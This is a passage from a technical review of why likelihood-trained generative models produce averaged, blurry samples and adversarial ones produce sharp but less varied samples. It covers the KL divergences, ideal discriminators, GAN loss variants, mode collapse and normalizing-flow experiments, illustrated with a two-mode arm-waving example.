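Huszár argued that likelihood is the wrong objective for a model whose only purpose is to produce realistic samples. He assumes that people find a sample less natural the less probable they think it is. If they have learned the distribution of real examples, p, the model should make its samples as probable as possible under p. That alone would make it repeat the most probable motion, so Huszár adds a term that rewards variety, which gives the reverse KL. He considers adversarial training closer to this objective than likelihood training, and offers a way to interpolate between likelihood and the reverse KL.

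Goodfellow's tutorial gives two reasons to doubt that the divergence explains the difference between VAEs and GANs. GANs trained to minimise the forward KL still generate sharp images and produce few modes. GANs also often produce fewer modes than their networks could represent, whereas minimising the reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can fit. He therefore attributes mode collapse to a defect in the training procedure. One of several explanations he suggests for the sharpness is that GANs and VAEs belong to different model families, since a GAN's output need not be a Gaussian around a decoded mean.

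Goodfellow's first reason rests on f-GAN. A trained discriminator gives the ratio p(x)/q(x) for each sample, and every f-divergence is the average of some function of this ratio. Nowozin and colleagues used this to train the same generator with different divergences. On 168,103 photographs of classrooms, they judged its samples equally realistic whether they used the standard GAN objective, the forward KL or the squared Hellinger.

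They also estimated how well each model covered held-out images of handwritten digits. The average log-likelihood was 416 for the forward KL, 319 for the reverse KL, 305 for the standard GAN and 445 for a VAE. Repeated runs differed by up to 50, so the forward KL's lead over the reverse KL is probably real, but the VAE's lead over the forward KL may be due to chance.

GAN training, however, usually replaces the generator's original objective with one that has a stronger gradient, and Nowozin and colleagues recommend the same replacement for other divergences. Shannon and colleagues prove that this changes which divergence the generator minimises. With the forward KL, the generator then approximately minimises the reverse KL. If the f-GAN classroom images came from a generator trained this way, they are weak evidence about the forward KL.

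Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, avoid the complication by training the discriminator in the usual way and computing the generator's divergence directly from the density ratio it estimates. With identical networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, strongly mode-seeking objectives gave too many green and brown images. The forward KL gave more varied colours and objects, with no visible loss of quality. They judged the images only by eye, so they could have missed small differences. Still, compared with the f-GAN images, this is better evidence that the forward KL does not cause blur by itself.

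None of these GANs minimises its stated divergence exactly, because in practice the discriminator only approximates the density ratio. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) shows that GANs with the usual generator objective succeed on a task where the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient, so that divergence alone cannot explain how GANs behave.

Recent one-step image generators, which compress the many steps of a diffusion model into one, also count against the simple explanation. *Uni-Instruct* (2025) reports a lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) for generators trained with divergences that favour covering all modes, such as the forward KL. FID measures the distance between generated and real images in a network's feature space, and lower is better. FID reflects variety as well as realism, so the improvement does not prove that each image looked sharper.

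### Changing the divergence without a discriminator

Zhang and colleagues tested how the choice of divergence affects a model like a VAE. They derived an upper bound on any f-divergence and could minimise this bound by ordinary training, without a discriminator. The reverse KL is undefined when p consists of isolated recordings, because the model also generates points where p is zero. They therefore added Gaussian noise to both the data and the model's output before comparing them.

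Zhang and colleagues first trained on 50,000 photographs of faces with the forward KL, then continued training separately with the forward and the reverse KL. The reverse KL gave sharper faces with less variety in pose, and also sharper handwritten digits. They note that this is somewhat at odds with f-GAN's finding that different divergences lead to similar results.

Misspecification may explain part of the disagreement. The decoder in these experiments outputs a Gaussian of fixed width, which describes faces poorly, and the choice of divergence matters most when the model is a poor fit. On a toy problem with seven clusters, the reverse KL covered all seven when the network was powerful enough. The face experiment also used different amounts of added noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the forward KL and 1.0 for the reverse KL, which could explain some of the difference in sharpness.

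### How much of Huszár's argument remains

Huszár's description of the errors is correct for misspecified models, as the single Gaussian shows. He also states that both directions of the KL divergence recover the true distribution if the model is flexible enough and there is enough data. His recommendation to avoid likelihood training whenever the goal is realistic samples therefore depends on the model being too simple.

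Li and Malik reply that a larger model is the better remedy. They add that minimizing the exact reverse KL to a finite set of recordings would force the model to give zero probability to any new motion. Huszár himself considers the reverse KL impractical as a training objective for a similar reason.

Li and Malik also propose a training method that is equivalent to maximum likelihood under certain conditions. It draws many samples from the generator, finds the sample closest to each recording, and moves that sample towards the recording. For the waving prompt, it moves samples near −1 towards left-arm recordings and samples near +1 towards right-arm recordings. If there were only one sample, the method would move it towards every recording, and it would settle at their average, as in regression.

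Li and Malik's generator adds no noise to its output. On handwritten digits, faces and small photographs, it produced varied samples that were not overly blurry, although Li and Malik acknowledge that the quality may not match the best models of the time. This is a fairly direct counterexample to the claim that likelihood training must produce blurry samples, but only to the extent that a deep network meets the conditions under which their objective is equivalent to maximum likelihood.

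Diffusion models provide a stricter test of whether the forward KL can keep many modes apart. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains them with an objective analogous to the forward KL on two-dimensional mixtures with up to 120 modes. A single Gaussian trained with the forward KL would spread over all the modes of such a mixture. The diffusion models' samples matched the target distribution more closely than those of earlier methods, many of which use objectives related to the reverse KL.

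## How does a discriminator treat an averaged motion?

A well-trained discriminator gives a half-raised wave a score close to zero, because generated clips contain such poses and recorded clips hardly ever do. Training the generator to raise that score moves it away from the average. What the generator produces instead depends on its loss and on whether the discriminator scores clips one at a time or in groups.

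### The best possible discriminator

Hold the generator fixed and look at one motion x. It occurs among real clips with density p(x) and among generated clips with density q(x), so its contribution to the GAN objective is

p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x))

This is largest when p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), which gives

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this in the original GAN paper. If half of all clips are real, D*(x) is the probability that x is real.

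In the earlier example, the waves are at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and minimizing the forward KL gives a broad Gaussian generator with mean 0 and variance 1.01.

| Position x | Real density p | Generated density q | Score D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (both arms halfway) | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.40 | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 0.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.35 | 0.00002 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 1 (right-arm wave) | 1.99 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
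| 1.5 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.13 | 0.00006 |

The score exceeds one half only between about 0.80 and 1.22, and in the mirrored range around −1.

Now write m for the even mixture of p and q. Since D* = p/2m, log D* equals log(p/m) − log 2, and the same step works for the generated clips. The objective becomes

−ln 4 + KL(p || m) + KL(q || m) = −ln 4 + 2 · JS(p, q)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Against an ideal discriminator, the generator therefore minimises JS. Its largest possible value is ln 2, or 0.69, and a generator that always outputs the average reaches it, because its clips and the real ones practically never coincide. A generator that produces only right-arm waves has a JS of 0.22, and one that produces both waves equally often has 0. The ideal discriminator labels 100%, 75% and 50% of clips correctly in these three cases.

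The proof that training reaches zero assumes that the discriminator attains its optimum after every step and that q itself can change freely. Real training changes q only indirectly, by adjusting network weights. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single updates of the two networks, because training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset.

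### Why the midpoint is unstable

The generator moves each sample in the direction that raises its score. For a sample at exactly 0, the pulls towards the two waves cancel. At 0.01, log D* already rises towards +1 with a slope of about 75, and at −0.01 it rises equally steeply towards −1, so any small displacement from 0 grows.

By contrast, squared error pulls a displaced answer back to the average. Its mean over balanced recordings is x² + 1 plus the scatter, with a slope of 2x that is zero only at x = 0. The average is also a balance point under the discriminator, but an unstable one.

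The instability doesn't depend on the generator being a broad Gaussian. Suppose that it always outputs exactly 0 and that the real waves lie at exactly −1 and +1. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, suggest adding noise to everything the discriminator receives, so that the two distributions overlap. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ,

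p(x)/q(x) = e^(−1/2σ²) · cosh(x/σ²)

which is smallest at x = 0 for every σ. The averaged pose always has the lowest score nearby. Arjovsky and Bottou prove a more general version, in which the gradient pulls each sample towards nearby real points and pushes it away from nearby generated ones.

The discriminator pushes the generator away from the averaged motion, and the result depends on whether the generator has a random input. If it does, it can map some noise values to a left-arm wave and others to a right-arm wave, and so learn both. A generator without one produces only one motion per prompt, so it also moves away from the average but ends up waving with the same arm every time.

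### What the choice of loss changes

The original loss, log(1 − D), gives almost no push where the discriminator rejects a sample, because its slope is proportional to the score, which is nearly zero there. At x = 0.01 the slope is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 75 for log D. Arjovsky and Bottou observed this effect when they trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze its generator and trained a new discriminator against it. As the discriminator improved, the generator's gradient shrank by several orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps.

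The usual remedy is the non-saturating loss, which trains the generator to raise log D. Shannon and colleagues show that it leads to the same end point as the original loss only if the generator can match the data exactly. Otherwise the non-saturating loss minimises a different divergence, which they call the softened reverse KL:

4 · KL(m || p)

They checked this by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two, with five discriminator updates for each of 4,000 generator updates. The original loss converged approximately to the minimum of the JS divergence, and the non-saturating loss to the minimum of the softened reverse KL.

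Arjovsky and Bottou had already derived this divergence in another form, as the reverse KL minus twice JS. The minus sign seemed to them a fault, since it seems to push the two distributions apart. Shannon and colleagues point out that the whole expression is still a proper divergence, minimized when the distributions match. Their result also answers an objection in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, which reported strong gradients between widely separated Gaussians, where JS is almost flat, because those gradients come from the softened reverse KL.

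A third option is the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator, called the critic, outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. The critic maximises the average score of real clips minus the average score of generated ones, under the constraint that the score can't change faster than the distance between clips. The maximum is the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real clips. *Operator learning meets inverse problems* (2025) lists two common ways to enforce the constraint, penalising the critic's gradient and clipping its weights.

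The table applies all three to the waving example. Every generator except the broad Gaussian has the same scatter as the data, 0.1, and the softened reverse KL omits its factor of 4.

| Generator | JS | Softened reverse KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 0.69 | 20.6 | 0.92 |
| Broad Gaussian | 0.40 | 8.7 | 0.47 |
| Only right-arm waves | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 90% right-arm waves | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
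| Both waves equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |

JS penalizes always averaging about three times as much as collapsing to one wave, and the non-saturating loss penalizes it about 160 times as much. This is a strong reason to expect an ordinary GAN to produce realistic but repetitive motion when its generator can't cover both waves.

The generators rank differently in the Wasserstein column. If we ignore the scatter, a generator with a single output anywhere between −1 and +1 has a distance of exactly 1, because half the data lie on each side. Absolute error gave the same tie in the wrist example. With the scatter included, a single output in the middle has a slightly smaller distance than a real wave, and the broad Gaussian's distance is smaller still. An exact Wasserstein critic thus rewards a generator for spreading its samples over both modes, but it does not push a generator with a single output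 away from the average.

### Moving between the two KL divergences

Huszár proposed a family of divergences that runs from the forward to the reverse KL:

JS_π = π · KL(p || πp + (1 − π)q) + (1 − π) · KL(q || πp + (1 − π)q)

At π = ½ this is the ordinary JS divergence. For π close to 0 it is proportional to the forward KL, and for π close to 1 to the reverse KL. π is the share of real clips among those the discriminator receives, so changing that share is the only change to training. (One sentence in Huszár's paper reverses the shares, but the definition here follows from his formula.) Huszár fits a single round Gaussian to elongated data. At π = 0.1 the fit covers the data, as it would under likelihood training, and at π = 0.99 it concentrates on a dense part.

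For well-separated modes, π has to be very small to have that effect. In the waving example, if one clip in ten is real, JS_π is 0.129 for the generator that makes only right-arm waves and 0.140 for the broad Gaussian, so it still favours collapse. With one real clip in twenty, the values are 0.082 and 0.075, so it favours the broad Gaussian. Huszár did not investigate whether such unbalanced training converges.

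A discriminator can even supply the gradient of the forward KL itself. *New Losses for Generative Adversarial Learning* (2018) derives the weight that each generated sample needs for this, D*/(1 − D*), and the corresponding weight for the reverse KL, log(D*/(1 − D*)). A positive weight makes the generator produce such samples more often, and a negative weight less often. For the broad Gaussian they are:

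| Sample | Forward KL weight | Reverse KL weight |
|---|---|---|
| Right-arm wave | 8.2 | 2.1 |
| Both arms halfway | 0 | −48 |

Minimizing the forward KL raises the probability of the real waves, which lowers the probability of the half-raised pose only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one. The reverse KL penalizes the half-raised pose directly.

### What it means to score clips one at a time

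The gradient for a generated clip comes from the slope of the discriminator's score at that clip, not from the clip's difference from a recording. A good right-arm wave therefore isn't penalized when the recording for the same prompt shows the left arm. The generator also doesn't have to match the timing of a particular walker's steps, so timing mismatches no longer push it to shrink the leg swing.

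Nothing determines which noise vector should produce which wave either. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a traditional GAN's mapping from noise to data as arbitrary. They add an incentive to learn one particular mapping, which makes adversarial training considerably more stable. Their deepest generator reaches an FID of 1.94 on ImageNet at 256 pixels in a single pass, so adversarial training remains competitive for images.

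The scores are not truly individual, however, because D* contains q, the distribution of everything the generator makes. The same flawless right-arm wave gets a different ideal score depending on the rest of the output:

- 0.89 if the generator is the broad Gaussian
- 0.50 if it produces both waves equally often
- 0.36 if 90% of its clips are right-arm waves
- 0.33 if it produces nothing else

The discriminator thus gives right-arm waves a lower score because they are too common, but the score doesn't indicate how to change them. If the generator makes only right-arm waves, D* is practically one third throughout that cluster, and its slope at the centre is only about 10⁻⁸⁵. No sample is pulled towards the missing left-arm waves, although JS is still 0.22.

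A real discriminator is never perfectly flat, and its accidental slopes can make things worse. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) explains that a discriminator that processes each example independently cannot make the generator's outputs differ from one another. All outputs can move towards the one point that currently scores highest. The discriminator then learns that this point is fake, and its gradients push the outputs elsewhere, but identical outputs receive identical gradients, so they never separate.

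### Discriminators that compare clips

Salimans and colleagues therefore let the discriminator use the rest of the batch, in a technique called minibatch discrimination. An extra layer compares each clip's internal features with those of every other clip in the batch and adds up the similarities. The discriminator still gives one score per clip, but when a batch contains near-identical waves, it can now treat their similarity as a sign that they are generated.

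*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler method called packing. The discriminator receives several clips together, all real or all generated, and gives them one joint label. In the waving example, two real clips show the same arm only half the time, while a generator that makes only right-arm waves always produces a matching pair.

| Clips per judgement | JS for a generator of right-arm waves only | Correct labels by an ideal discriminator |
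|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.57 | 97% |

The generator that always averages stays at 0.69 however many samples are packed, so packing narrows the gap between the two failures. Lin, Khetan and colleagues found that packing two images raised the number of digit combinations that a GAN reproduced from about 79 to all 1,000. Packing adds weights only to the discriminator's first layer, whereas minibatch discrimination needed a discriminator with about eleven times as many weights in the same experiment.

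Comparing groups of clips does not always prevent averaging. In feature matching, another technique from Salimans and colleagues, the generator is trained to match the average of the discriminator's internal features over many real clips. If the only feature were the position x, the averaging generator would match the real average of 0. A feature such as x² would distinguish them, because it averages 1.01 in the data and 0.01 for the averaging generator. Feature matching therefore prevents averaging only if the discriminator has learned features whose averages differ between real and averaged motions.

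*The relativistic discriminator* (2018) trains the discriminator to estimate the probability that a real sample is more realistic than a randomly drawn generated one. Because the pairing is random, the real sample is still not a target for the generated one. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that an ordinary GAN can settle with all its samples barely past a single boundary between real and fake, whereas the relative comparison keeps a boundary near each real sample. With identical gradient penalties, the generator trained with the relativistic loss covered all 1,000 of those digit combinations, while the one trained with the ordinary loss covered 693.

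Earlier work that Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues cite proves that no mode-dropping solution is a local minimum of the relativistic loss. But in the waving example, the ideal relativistic critic is also flat within the right-arm cluster, so it gives samples there no gradient toward the left-arm waves, even though the loss permits a path to them. Huang and colleagues caution that gradient descent may not find such a path, and training diverged in their experiments unless they penalised the discriminator's slope on both real and generated samples.

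### What happens with a finite dataset

All these numbers assume that p is the true distribution of human waving. Training uses only a finite set of recordings, and Li and Malik (2018) stress in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that this makes a large difference. A discriminator of unlimited capacity could memorise the recordings and reject everything else. The JS between a finite set and any continuous generator is always ln 2, so the averaging, collapsed and perfect generators would all get 0.69, and adding more recordings would not change this. The forward KL, by contrast, still improves as the model's density at the recordings rises.

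Arjovsky and Bottou reach a similar conclusion by analyzing the generator. A network that turns a few hundred noise values into a ten-second clip can produce only clips on a thin surface in the 52,600-dimensional space. If the real motions lie on another thin surface, a perfect discriminator exists however close the two surfaces are. In their image experiment, discriminators trained from scratch sometimes achieved perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked very good.

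GANs work anyway because the discriminators used in practice are networks of limited size and training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, notes that guarantees for finite data become meaningful only with a restricted class of discriminators. But Li and Malik cite a proof that a discriminator of moderate size can't, in general, detect that a generator has dropped modes.

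### The discriminator as a learned measure of similarity

Huang, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling*, treat the restriction as an advantage. In their view, a GAN minimises whatever difference its discriminator can find, so the design of that network determines which differences count. A convolutional discriminator, for example, may be insensitive to small shifts of an image. Applied along the time axis of a motion clip, the same design would make a wave that starts two frames later nearly equivalent to the original, whereas squared error would penalise the shift.

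The number of samples needed to estimate the exact Wasserstein distance reliably grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, while the number needed for a difference measured by a network grows in proportion to the network's number of weights. The exact distance favoured averaging in the waving example, but a critic network may rank the same generators differently.

A discriminator's design can also hide faults. Suppose a discriminator scores the left and right arms separately. In balanced data, each arm is up in half the clips and down in the other half, so this discriminator rejects a half-raised arm. But it cannot detect the fault in clips where both arms are up or both are down, provided each arm is up half the time. A generator trained against it could therefore still produce symmetric motions that nobody recorded, without averaging.

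## What happens when one generator is trained both ways?

The same network produces more realistic images after adversarial training than after likelihood training, but it then gives real images a far lower probability density. Comparisons of VAEs with GANs can't establish this, because the two differ in their models as well as their losses. Normalising flows allow a cleaner experiment, because their density at any sample x has an exact formula:

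log q(x) = log n(z) − log |det J|

Here n is the density of the noise, z is the noise vector that produces x, and J is the matrix of derivatives of x with respect to z. The determinant of J measures how much the flow stretches or shrinks a small volume around z. Researchers can therefore compute a flow's density after training it either way, which they cannot do with an ordinary GAN.

### The same flow on faces

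In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained the same generator once by likelihood and once as a Wasserstein GAN. The generator was Real NVP, a type of flow, in three sizes with 7, 13 and 19 invertible transformations. They used more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and added mirrored copies to balance the faces between left and right.

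Adversarial training produced more coherent faces than likelihood training, and the difference was most visible with the smallest model. The small flow trained by likelihood learned only patches that looked right locally. This fits the earlier argument about misspecification, since the choice of loss should matter most when the model is too simple for the data.

Likelihood training gave held-out images higher densities than adversarial training did. Researchers often report density in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode one colour value, and fewer bits mean higher density. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 brightness levels needs 8 bits. The largest flow needed 4.27 bits on held-out faces after likelihood training, but more than 8 after adversarial training. The adversarially trained flow gave all 19,867 held-out faces low densities, so a few outliers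 do not explain the result.

The adversarial flow, however, needed −1.12 bits per dimension on its own samples. This figure can be negative because a density can exceed 1, but here it indicates a fault. Danihelka and colleagues add random noise one brightness level wide to every colour value in the data, which by itself keeps the data's true figure at 0 or above. The adversarial samples therefore fill less space than that noise does, about 0.46 of a brightness level per colour value.

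Running held-out faces backwards through the flow shows the same mismatch. The recovered noise values should have a standard deviation of 1. The first two had standard deviations of 1.06 and 1.03 after likelihood training, but 3.95 and 8.96 after adversarial training. This means many real faces correspond to noise that the adversarially trained generator would hardly ever draw.

Danihelka and colleagues also trained a separate critic, which the generators never learned from, to estimate the distance between generated and held-out faces. The smallest and largest flows trained adversarially produced faces about equally far from the held-out ones. The flows' quality seems to have depended more on the critic that trained them than on their size.

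### The same flow on digits and small photographs

In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) ran a similar comparison on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and added a third objective that combines the two losses. They judged the generated photographs by the Inception score, which is high when a classifier labels each image confidently and the labels vary. They judged the generated digits by a variant, the MODE score, which also depends on how closely the label frequencies match those in the training data and has a maximum of about 10.

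| Data | Training | Sample score (higher is better) | Negative log-likelihood on test images (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Likelihood | 7.42 | −3,335 nats |
| Digits | Adversarial | 9.24 | −1,604 nats |
| Digits | Both | 9.37 | −3,343 nats |
| CIFAR-10 | Likelihood | 2.92 | 3.54 bits per dimension |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 5.76 | 8.53 bits per dimension |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 3.90 | 4.21 bits per dimension |

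On CIFAR-10, the combined loss gives a compromise between the two pure methods. On digits, it appears to beat both on sample score and likelihood, but the two measures come from different points in training. The sample score is the highest each method reached, while the likelihood is from the model with the best validation result.

The later version of the paper also gives the exact negative log-likelihoods (lower is better) at the point where each method had its best digit score. They are −3,288 nats for likelihood training, −3,122 for the combined loss and +26,350 for adversarial training. The combined loss is worse than likelihood training here, so its wins on the two measures may not come from the same trained model. The adversarial model with the best digit score also has a far worse likelihood than the −1,604 in the table.

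Overfitting doesn't explain the poor likelihoods, which worsened throughout adversarial training and did so equally on training and held-out images. Besides the loss, the runs also differed in batch size and learning rate. In the paper's first version, Grover and colleagues list batches of 200 digits for likelihood training and 100 for adversarial training, with a learning rate ten times as high for likelihood training.

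Grover and colleagues also built a deliberately trivial baseline, a mixture with one narrow Gaussian centred on each training image. For a range of widths, it had both a better sample score and a better held-out likelihood than the adversarial flow with the best samples. Its samples are training images with a little noise, so it is useless as a generator. So the sample scores do not detect copying, and the adversarial likelihoods were poor even by a very low standard.

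### How good samples get a terrible likelihood

In the waving example, a generator can score worse than a uniform distribution even if every wave it makes is realistic. The real waves again cluster around −1 and +1, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Model | Samples | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The data distribution | Realistic waves with either arm | 0.19 |
| Uniform from −1.5 to +1.5 | Mostly unrealistic | −1.10 |
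| Broad Gaussian | Mostly unrealistic | −1.42 |
| Both waves, but with a scatter of 0.01 | Realistic waves with either arm | −47.0 |
| Right-arm waves only, with a scatter of 0.1 | Realistic waves with one arm | −99.1 |

The fourth model makes both waves equally often, but its waves are too alike, so most real waves lie many of the model's standard deviations from the centre. The penalty grows with the square of that distance. We therefore can't tell from a likelihood below the uniform baseline whether a generator has stopped making waves with one arm or has only lost the variation within each kind of wave.

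For the digits, Grover and colleagues measured how much each flow shrinks a small volume of noise. The average of log |det J| was −4,170 after likelihood training and −15,588 after adversarial training. Over the 784 pixels, that is an average shrinkage per direction of about 200 times after likelihood training and about 430 million times after adversarial training. They read the greater shrinkage as a sign of mode collapse. But a MODE score of 9.24 would hardly be possible if any of the ten digits were missing, so the lost variety was probably within the digits, as in the fourth row.

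The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. As the first section explained, a model that outputs noise 99% of the time can still have an excellent likelihood. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* reverses this construction by changing any model so that it outputs near-copies of training images 99% of the time. The model's samples now look real, but its log-likelihood falls by at most 4.61 nats, when differences between models on CIFAR-10 can run to thousands. Which measure matters depends on the use. Compression needs some probability on every plausible image, while filling in a damaged photograph may need only one plausible answer.

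Researchers who can't compute a GAN's likelihood often estimate it by placing a small Gaussian on each of many generated samples and measuring the density of test images under that mixture. These estimates are unreliable. In a comparison on handwritten digits in the same paper, a simple clustering model scored 313 nats, higher than the 243 for samples from the true distribution. Grover and colleagues checked a second method, annealed importance sampling, against the exact likelihoods of their flows. It ranked the adversarial flow first, although that flow had by far the worst exact likelihood.

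Nowozin and colleagues also placed Gaussians on samples to estimate the likelihoods given earlier for GANs trained with different divergences, such as 416 nats for the forward KL. The ranking of those likelihoods is therefore poor evidence about which divergence covers the data best.

### Nearly the same networks as a VAE and as a GAN

In their 2018 paper on discriminators as learned measures of similarity, Huang and colleagues trained a VAE and a Wasserstein GAN with nearly identical networks on about 1,500 images of handwritten 8s, at resolutions up to 512 by 512 pixels. The pen strokes are so thin that two different 8s barely overlap, so their pixel-by-pixel average is a pair of faint grey 8s. At high resolution, some VAE samples looked just like such an average, while the GAN's samples were sharp at every resolution.

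The other test checked whether a generator learns a rule. Each training image showed five digits that sum to 25, which only 5,631 five-digit combinations do. Both models trained on 80% of these combinations, and a classifier read the digits in the images they generated. The GAN's sums clustered more tightly around 25 than the VAE's. The GAN also generated more of both the training combinations and the held-out ones, so in this case the adversarial loss did not reduce coverage.

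Huang and colleagues could not explain why the VAE covered fewer combinations than a baseline that drew each digit independently. The classifier may have misread blurry digits. The comparison isolates the effect of the objective less well than the flow experiments do, because only the VAE assumes output noise.

Huang and colleagues also trained a generator without a discriminator network, using a direct estimate of the Wasserstein distance between batches of images. The generated digits were decent but blurry, and on CIFAR-10 the method produced no meaningful images. This agrees with the waving example, where moving a generator's single output away from the average did not reduce the exact Wasserstein distance. The sharpness of Wasserstein GANs thus seems to come from the critic network rather than the distance it approximates.

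### Moving gradually from one loss to the other

A simple way to use both losses is to train the generator by likelihood first and adversarially afterwards. Zhao, Cong and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Maximum Likelihood and Adversarial Learning via α-Divergence*, found that the adversarial stage can erase what the generator learned in the first. This happened within 20 iterations on digits and on a mixture of 25 Gaussians.

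They therefore change the objective gradually, using the α-divergence:

D_α = [1 − ∫ q(x)^α · p(x)^(1−α) dx] / (α(1 − α))

As α approaches 0 this becomes the forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it becomes the reverse KL. Training starts with the forward KL, slowly raises α, and ends with an adversarial stage that minimises the reverse KL. On the 25 Gaussians, this kept most of the modes and was more stable than purely adversarial training across ten runs. On images, digits mostly kept their class and faces their head pose through the transition, while edges and backgrounds became sharper.

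On CIFAR-10, FID fell from 33.7 for a standard GAN to 28.1. Both figures are poor by current standards, and the improvement may not carry over to stronger models.

A gradual transition can't fix a model that is too simple. The α-divergence is lower for the broad Gaussian up to about α = 0.31, and above that it is lower for the narrow one that covers only right-arm waves. A generator that can produce only a single Gaussian would still lose one of the waves during the transition.

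Combining the losses in one model causes a related problem, which *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* attributes to the simple output distributions that such models usually assume. If the likelihood term assumes independent Gaussian noise on every pixel, it rewards blurry averages that the adversarial term penalises.

### Recent models trained with both losses

The experiments above used small images and networks that are now outdated. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, applied an adversarial loss to strong diffusion and autoregressive image models that others had already trained by likelihood or a related loss. The method needs no separate discriminator. It keeps a frozen copy of the model, q_ref, and uses the two densities to define one:

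D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + q_ref(x))

Training adjusts q so that D is high on real images and low on images from the frozen copy. The ideal discriminator is p/(p + q_ref), so with unlimited capacity the best q is the data distribution. Unlike plain likelihood training, this loss directly lowers the density of samples the model makes too often, such as a half-raised wave. After each round, the improved model replaces the frozen copy. Each round takes less than 1% as many iterations as the original training.

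The table gives the FID without guidance, a common technique that steers samples towards more typical images during generation.

| Model | Images | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM (diffusion) | CIFAR-10 | 1.97 | 1.38 |
| EDM2-S (diffusion) | ImageNet, 64 pixels | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L (diffusion) | ImageNet, 512 pixels | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| VAR-d16 (autoregressive) | ImageNet, 256 pixels | 11.33 | 3.12 |
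| VAR-d30 (autoregressive) | ImageNet, 256 pixels | 4.74 | 1.79 |

Zheng and colleagues also continued training on CIFAR-10 with the original loss, as a control. The FID didn't improve, and it got worse when they discarded the optimiser's internal state. The network and starting weights were the same for both losses, so this is better evidence than the flow experiments that the loss matters in a modern model. The size of the gain is less certain, because they tried many settings and reported those with the best FID.

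The optimum of the version they use in practice is also no longer exactly the data distribution. They scale the log-ratio of the two densities by a factor β, typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the optimum proportional to p^(1/β) · q_ref^(1−1/β). If the data contain left-arm and right-arm waves equally often but the frozen copy makes 60% left-arm waves, the optimum for β = 0.1 has only 2.5% left-arm waves. Zheng and colleagues stop well before the optimum and work in rounds, but training with their loss for too long could distort the balance between modes.

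Other recent work supports this. Lin, Yang and colleagues lowered an existing model's FID from 8.26 to 3.63 with adversarial post-training (*Continuous Adversarial Flow Models*, 2026). *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) formulates Zheng and colleagues' loss for text.

Flows have also improved without a discriminator. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a flow by likelihood alone and got ImageNet results competitive with those of other leading types of image generator. They add Gaussian noise to the training images because likelihood training becomes unstable without it. As a result, the flow generates noisy images that need denoising.

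The cleaning step can bring back the average. With little noise, the images had rich texture but poor structure. More noise gave good structure, but cleaning in a single step left the images blurry, because the best single-step estimate is the mean of all clean images that fit the noisy one. In the waving example, 42% of the cleaned samples fall between −0.7 and +0.7 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.2% do when it is 0.3. Chen and colleagues solve the blurring by cleaning in several small steps, and five were enough for good images.

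Flows trained in other ways can do better still. *Normalizing Flow Maps* (Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues, 2026) trains flows with losses that match the data at many noise levels, and reports better FIDs than likelihood-trained flows with the same number of parameters. *Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (2025) replaces the flow's exact inverse with a learned network that turns noise into images, and gets better images from a smaller model. So some of the weakness of likelihood-trained flows comes from how they generate samples, not from the likelihood itself.

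### What flows can and cannot show about motion

The gap between likelihood and sample quality does not depend on images, so it should appear in motion as well. But the flow experiments do not test the half-raised wave, because a flow maps different noise vectors to different outputs and so can't give the same average motion every time. A flow that lacks capacity fails differently, as when the small face model produced patches that were only locally correct. In motion, this might look like a clip in which each limb moves plausibly but the limbs don't fit together.

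Motion data also make likelihoods harder to interpret. HumanML3D describes each frame with 263 numbers, but a skeleton with fixed bone lengths has only about 67 free values per frame. The other numbers are almost entirely determined by these and by the neighbouring frames. A flow can therefore raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating probability ever more tightly around data that fit these relationships, even if it learns nothing new about how people move. Adding noise removes this problem, but the likelihood then depends heavily on the amount of noise.

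The method of Zheng and colleagues is closer to current motion generators, many of which are diffusion models or autoregressive models that choose among movement tokens. But the image models it improved already produced sharp images, so their results do not show whether an adversarial loss can fix a generator that produces averaged motions.

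## Does the same averaging appear in images, video, speech and text?

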